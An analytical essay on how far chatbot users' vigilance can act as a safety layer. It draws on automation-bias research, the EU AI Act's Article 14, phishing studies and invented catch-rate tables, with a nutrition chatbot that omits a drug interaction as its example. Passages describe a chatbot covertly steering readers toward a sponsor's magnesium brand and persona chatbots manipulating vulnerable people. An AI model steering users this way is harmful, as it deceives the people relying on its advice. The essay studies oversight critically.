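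Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, says that this reduces over-reliance. It should work against complacency in particular, because the user has to think even when he expects the AI to be right, and it gives him regular practice at working without help. But at 20 seconds a question, a user with 200 questions a week would spend more than an hour on it, or about 33 minutes for every error the model makes if it is wrong 1% of the time. It would make more sense to require this only when a mistake would be serious. Committing first also does little for someone who has no idea of the answer, and a bored user could type anything just to see the AI's response.

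Warnings stay effective longer if their appearance changes. In the app experiment, students who saw changing warnings rejected 76% of risky apps after three weeks, down 11 points from the start, compared with 55% when the warnings stayed the same. Interrupting people less often might help more, since Claude Code's users rejected plans much more readily than single commands.

Making corrections easy also helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI beforehand. A favourable view of a chatbot's creator might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

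Staged verification lets people inspect the evidence step by step, ideally before they read the conclusion. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for food scientists that shows a summary of the retrieved evidence before the answer. Users can then trace the answer back through the facts behind it to excerpts from the original papers. Six researchers tried it, and some found mismatches between the answer and its evidence. But the study had no comparison group and didn't count how many errors people caught, so it shows only that specialists can use such a system.

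A controlled comparison was less encouraging. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the language model moderately less when they used the interface, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less, so measuring trust alone would have given too favorable a picture. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small change in reliance.

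Evidence is most likely to help when checking it takes much less effort than answering the question from scratch. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance in that case and can increase it otherwise. The question about magnesium and doxycycline should qualify, since a linked table of drug interactions would answer it in seconds. A link to the writer's own articles might not answer it. Lee and colleagues found that users can't verify information missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. If the writer has never mentioned doxycycline, the passages behind the chatbot's reply would all be accurate statements about magnesium, and only a reader who already knew about the interaction would notice the omission.

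## How much can an oversight arrangement rely on users' vigilance?

Companies already rely on users to notice mistakes like the one about magnesium. Many chatbots display a line telling people to check important information, and the companies' contracts with users go further. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require people to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it. Users also accept that they act on it at their own risk, and OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid over the previous year, whichever is more.

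OpenAI's separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contain the same warning about inaccurate output, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also quotes the finance company Credit Karma telling people to "always verify" its chatbots' output, and has a similar clause from Google's NotebookLM.

Businesses that build on these models also accept responsibility for checking outputs. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating their accuracy. Under the company's *Service Terms*, anyone who makes a custom version of ChatGPT agrees that they, not OpenAI, are responsible for output based on the material and instructions they supplied.

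If the nutrition writer's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would have made the firm that runs the service responsible for checking the output. That firm could use a similar clause to pass the responsibility to readers, who can't pass it any further. OpenAI also tells people not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice, but that warning does little to help the pharmacist, who is a professional himself.

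These clauses show who has agreed to check, but they aren't evidence that anyone does.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act requires more than a warning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding an output or stopping the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

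As of December 2026, none of this applies yet. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under EU product-safety law. Most high-risk systems on the market by then will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

Even then, Article 14 probably won't help the pharmacist. It covers only high-risk AI systems, and a nutrition chatbot is unlikely to count as one unless the law treats it as a medical device. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that only 5% to 15% of AI systems are high-risk. Article 14 also concerns people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and the organisation deploying the system must choose people with the right skills. The pharmacist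 is just asking about his tablets, and nobody has assigned him oversight.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the rule will achieve much even where it applies. It requires awareness of automation bias but doesn't require that the bias be reduced. The provider must create that awareness, although the causes of the bias include people's motivation and how the deploying organisation arranges their work. The rule will also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased means knowing what an unbiased person would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

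### Can people oversee these systems at all?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. People follow incorrect advice and override correct advice. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify, which suggests that a one-line notice under a chatbot's reply may do little to prevent it.

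Green's second objection is that oversight policies create a false sense of security and shift blame to the people with the least power. For example, Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the companies had supplied the system and police leaders had chosen to use it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show experimentally that people can oversee the algorithm and to win public approval.

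Defenders of oversight accept much of this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) asks under what conditions oversight is effective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) answer in detail in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They treat oversight as one safety layer within a larger system, and argue that an organisation must deliberately assign it to suitable people. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a practical way to do so.

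Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three roles. Some overseers correct single outputs as they appear, others look for patterns across many outputs and can change the system, and others enforce legal duties.

Both sides agree that badly designed oversight fails, but they disagree about what should happen before anyone relies on it. Green wants experimental evidence first. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for planning oversight, which they tried on four cases, including hiring and air traffic control. The exercise helped clarify who was responsible for what, but it didn't provide the evidence Green wants because it didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors.

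Neither side's argument supports relying on ordinary readers. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight "does not arise incidentally", and *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight personnel from a system's users. One person can fill both roles, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic system, corrects its errors and reports them. But a hospital gives the radiologist the authority and means to do that. The pharmacist can refuse the chatbot's advice but can't correct it for the next reader.

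Green's evidence may lead us to underestimate the pharmacist, though. He can look up magnesium in a table of drug interactions, while a judge has no such way to check whether a defendant will reoffend. The infection is also his own, so he has more reason to care about the answer.

### A user layer as three chances

A user catches a failure only if he checks the answer, finds the fault and acts on what he found. The chance of catching it is therefore:

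chance of checking × chance of detecting the fault if he checks × chance of acting if he detects it

The figures below are invented, to show how the three steps combine.

| | Checks | Detects | Acts | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, no familiar name | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 24% |
| The same user, with trust halving the checks | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 12% |
| The same user, with trust cutting every step by a fifth | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 12% |
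| Careful specialist, no familiar name | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 77% |
| The same specialist, with trust halving the checks | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 38% |

None of the three chances is especially low for the ordinary user, yet he misses 76 of every 100 failures. If trust leads him to check half as often, he catches half as many, but his misses rise only to 88 because he caught few to begin with. The same change raises the specialist's misses from 23 to 62, so trust again does the most damage to the user whose checks were most useful.

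The third row shows why measuring checking alone isn't enough. A reader who trusts the writer might explain away an odd sentence, or notice a mistake and give her the benefit of the doubt. People judged errors by a celebrity's digital twin less harshly, which might be an example of this. Small losses at each step can together do as much harm as a large loss at one.

Multiplying the average checking rate by the average detection rate can also mislead when users differ. Suppose half the users are experts who would detect 90% of faults if they checked, and half are novices who would detect 30%, so the average is 60%. Suppose also that half of all answers are checked. If experts check 80% of their answers and novices 20%, the group catches 39% of faults. If experts check 20% and novices 80%, it catches only 21%, although multiplying the averages gives 30% in both cases. Trust or complacency among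 experts could produce the second result, and a company that measured only averages would not see it.

Vigilant users also reject some answers that are right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users catch 24% of those, or about two. If they also reject 1% of the 990 correct answers, they lose about ten correct answers in the process. Rejecting a correct answer is harmless if the user then looks it up, but not if the user stops taking a medicine they need.

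### Why many users are not many independent reviewers

Adding reviewers can make up for weak ones. If each reviewer catches 24% of failures and their misses are independent, two will catch 42% and ten will catch 94%. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies this idea to systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. It requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

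Readers of the same writer are not independent in this way. They follow her because they trust her, so a chatbot with her name and familiar tone makes them all less vigilant at once. Many also learned what they know about nutrition from her, so they will tend to miss the same things. If she has never written about antibiotics, thousands of loyal readers may know a lot about magnesium but not that it interferes with doxycycline.

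The same trust can also weaken other safeguards. If the firm's testers are fans of the writer, or the writer assumes that the firm has tested everything, two safeguards may fail for the same reason. The lawyers in *Lacey* had reviewers at two firms, but nobody checked the citations.

### The case for users as an alarm

The case for relying on users is stronger if their job is to alert the provider, because then only one of them has to notice a fault. Suppose a fault reaches 200 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of noticing it. The chance that all 200 miss it is 0.98^200, or about 2%, so the chance that at least one notices is about 98%. The provider could then correct the answer for everyone who asks later.

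Users' vigilance can work well as an alarm for the provider, but it does little to protect those 200 people. On average, 49 people see the bad advice before the first person notices the fault, and 196 of the 200 never notice it.

Security research provides evidence for this use of vigilance. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a large company. Researchers sent about 14,700 employees simulated phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a harmful link or file or giving away a password. Employees could press a button to report suspicious emails.

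Nearly a third of the employees clicked on at least one fake email, so most individual defences looked poor over time. But employees kept reporting throughout the study. The researchers estimated that 8 to 25 of every 100 people targeted in an attack would report it. About a tenth of reports arrived within five minutes. At the low end, the chance of getting a report in the first five minutes is only a little better than even, but more reports would soon follow.

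Reports of real attacks were useful too. In the last five months, they would have let the company detect 252 large phishing campaigns early. Only 68% of reports were accurate, but the workload was manageable because software sorted them first, leaving staff about 1.5 a day to handle.

### What the alarm needs

The company had a reporting button, software to sort the reports and staff who wanted to stop the attacks. A chatbot's users may have none of these. The table shows how the 98% figure changes when conditions are less favourable.

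| What happens among 200 people who meet the fault | Chance that the alarm works |
|---|---|
| 2% notice independently, and all of them report it | 98% |
| The same, but the provider acts only after three reports | 76% |
| 2% notice, but only one in ten of them reports it | 33% |
| Half of faults fool everyone, and 4% notice each of the others | 50% |

In the last row, an average of 2% of users still notice the fault, but not independently. Even with 2,000 users, the alarm would still work only half the time, because adding people doesn't help with a fault that fools everyone. In the third row, 2,000 users would restore the 98%, but on average about 500 would meet the fault before the first report.

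Readers need an easy way to report problems. A useful report says what was wrong and includes the conversation, but a thumbs-down button might record only that somebody disliked the answer. Readers also need a reason to report. In the phishing experiment, people who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave the job to the other. With thousands of readers and no official overseer, each reader could easily assume that someone else has complained.

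Someone who can change the chatbot also has to read users' reports. Users might report the mistake to the nutrition writer, who has no access to the system, while the firm that runs it never hears about the problem.

Steering creates a worse problem, because the report may go to the company that arranged it. If the firm sells a magnesium brand a place in the chatbot's answers, it already knows about the favouritism, so readers would need someone outside the firm to complain to. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can investigate after a complaint, but mainly where one company makes both the model and the chatbot, or where the chatbot is part of a very large online platform. A complaint about a small firm's chatbot would usually go to a national authority, and failing to disclose a sponsor might not break the Act's rules.

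Finally, users have to be able to see the fault. If a chatbot recommends the sponsored brand in 60% of its answers, each reader sees one plausible recommendation, and only somebody with the logs can see the pattern. Other harms build up slowly, so there may be no single message worth reporting. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries that chatbots with human personalities, some of them copied from celebrities, can harm vulnerable people through months of seemingly insignificant conversations.

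### What phishing training suggests about training users

It seems sensible to train users who are part of a safety system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how well this works against phishing. UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees simulated phishing emails about once a month for eight months. It randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to none. Employees in a training group saw the lesson immediately after clicking on a fake link, while the others saw an error page.

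On average, trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. About 10% of all employees had clicked at least once after the first month, and 56% had by the end. Employees who had recently completed their required annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

One reason is that few people engaged with the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on later emails, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In the earlier phishing experiment, employees even clicked more after voluntary training. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said that it made them feel safe, although they had just failed a test.

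The design of the phishing email mattered far more than training did. Only 1.8% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about holiday policy. A company could therefore make its staff look vigilant by testing them with emails that are easy to recognise as phishing. A chatbot provider could do the same by testing its users with absurd mistakes.

The comparison with chatbots has limits. A phishing email usually arrives uninvited and has no legitimate purpose, so employees lose little by deleting it. The pharmacist asked the chatbot a question, most of its other answers are good, and he still needs to know when to take his tablets. This makes his task harder, although having a question in mind may help him notice an answer that doesn't fit.

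An alarm also works better for phishing than for chatbot mistakes, because attackers often send the same email to many people. A language model may word its answer differently for each reader and make the mistake for only some of them. The 200 people in the calculation must also all have seen the mistake. If one reader in 500 asks about magnesium and doxycycline, 200 such conversations require 100,000 readers.

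The company's staff and its security team also wanted to stop the same adversary, whereas a chatbot's provider may not entirely want its readers to become good at spotting its sponsors.

### What an evaluator should demand

Before counting users as a safeguard, an evaluator should ask for evidence of how many failures they catch. Testers can get this by planting errors in a closed trial, where nobody will act on the advice. The trial should include:

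- errors of known difficulty in the chatbot's real subjects, including omissions and accurate advice that favours a sponsor
- users grouped by their scores on tests of subject knowledge and AI literacy
- the creator's name for a random half of each group and no name for the rest, with existing followers among the participants
- repeated sessions over weeks, with new users joining at each stage
- records of whether people followed the advice, looked it up or reported it, and how many correct answers they rejected.

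Testing users both with and without the creator's name is essential, because they might do well in an anonymous test and badly with the product they will actually use. If the name cuts the catch rate from 24% to 12%, a trial with one planted error per person needs about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding out whether the name affects experts more than novices would take considerably more people.

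The evaluator should also adjust the results to match the real audience. Suppose pharmacists catch 60% of drug-related errors and other readers catch 2%. If pharmacists are 5% of the people who ask about drugs, users as a whole will catch about 5% of the errors. A company that recruited only pharmacists for its trial could truthfully report 60%, but that figure would greatly overstate how many errors users of its public chatbot catch.

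Small trials also give imprecise estimates. If 80 users each see one planted error and 20 of them catch it, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 35%. An evaluator who wants to be safe should assume that users catch 17% of errors, and ask for a new trial whenever the provider changes the model, signs a sponsor or puts a different name on the chatbot.

Overestimating users' vigilance is most dangerous with the users who are expected to catch the most errors. Suppose the other safeguards let through 10 wrong answers in every 1,000. If a company assumes that its specialist users catch 77% of them, it will expect specialists to miss about two. If trust has reduced the true rate to 38%, they will miss about six. The company might have decided against a second reviewer because it expected only two misses.

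Without such a trial, an evaluator should judge the other safeguards as if users would catch nothing. This assumption is too pessimistic, since some users do catch errors, but it prevents a company from justifying weaker testing by hoping that its customers will catch them.

Planted errors can show how many people report a fault, but someone should also submit a few test reports and see how long the provider takes to respond. A reporting button is of little use if nobody reads the reports for a month.

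### Who is responsible if users miss the error?

OpenAI's agreement with a builder settles what the two can expect of each other, but doesn't by itself settle what an injured reader can claim from either. OpenAI acknowledges that its limits on liability apply only as far as the law allows. Whatever the courts decide, it is a poor answer for a company to say that users should have checked if it had no evidence that they would.

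A better guide to responsibility is who could have prevented the harm. The firm that runs the writer's chatbot usually has the most control, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions, sells any placements and can read the logs. It should bear most of the responsibility for errors it could have found by testing. If it arranged for the chatbot to steer users toward a product, it should bear all the responsibility except the writer's share. The company that trained the model is responsible for known weaknesses it failed to disclose, but it may know nothing about the magnesium brand.

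The writer can't read every reply, but many readers don't check the replies because they trust her name. Before lending her name, she could ask for the results of a trial like the one above, read a sample of answers, and secure the right to withdraw it. If she takes the fee and does none of this, she shares responsibility for the mistakes that result from her readers' trust.

The pharmacist is responsible for less, because he had no power over the chatbot and no duty to watch it. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. If he notices the mistake and takes both tablets anyway, that's his own decision. If he repeats the advice to a customer without checking it, he has also failed in a professional duty, much as the lawyers in *Lacey* did when they filed a colleague's citations without reading them.
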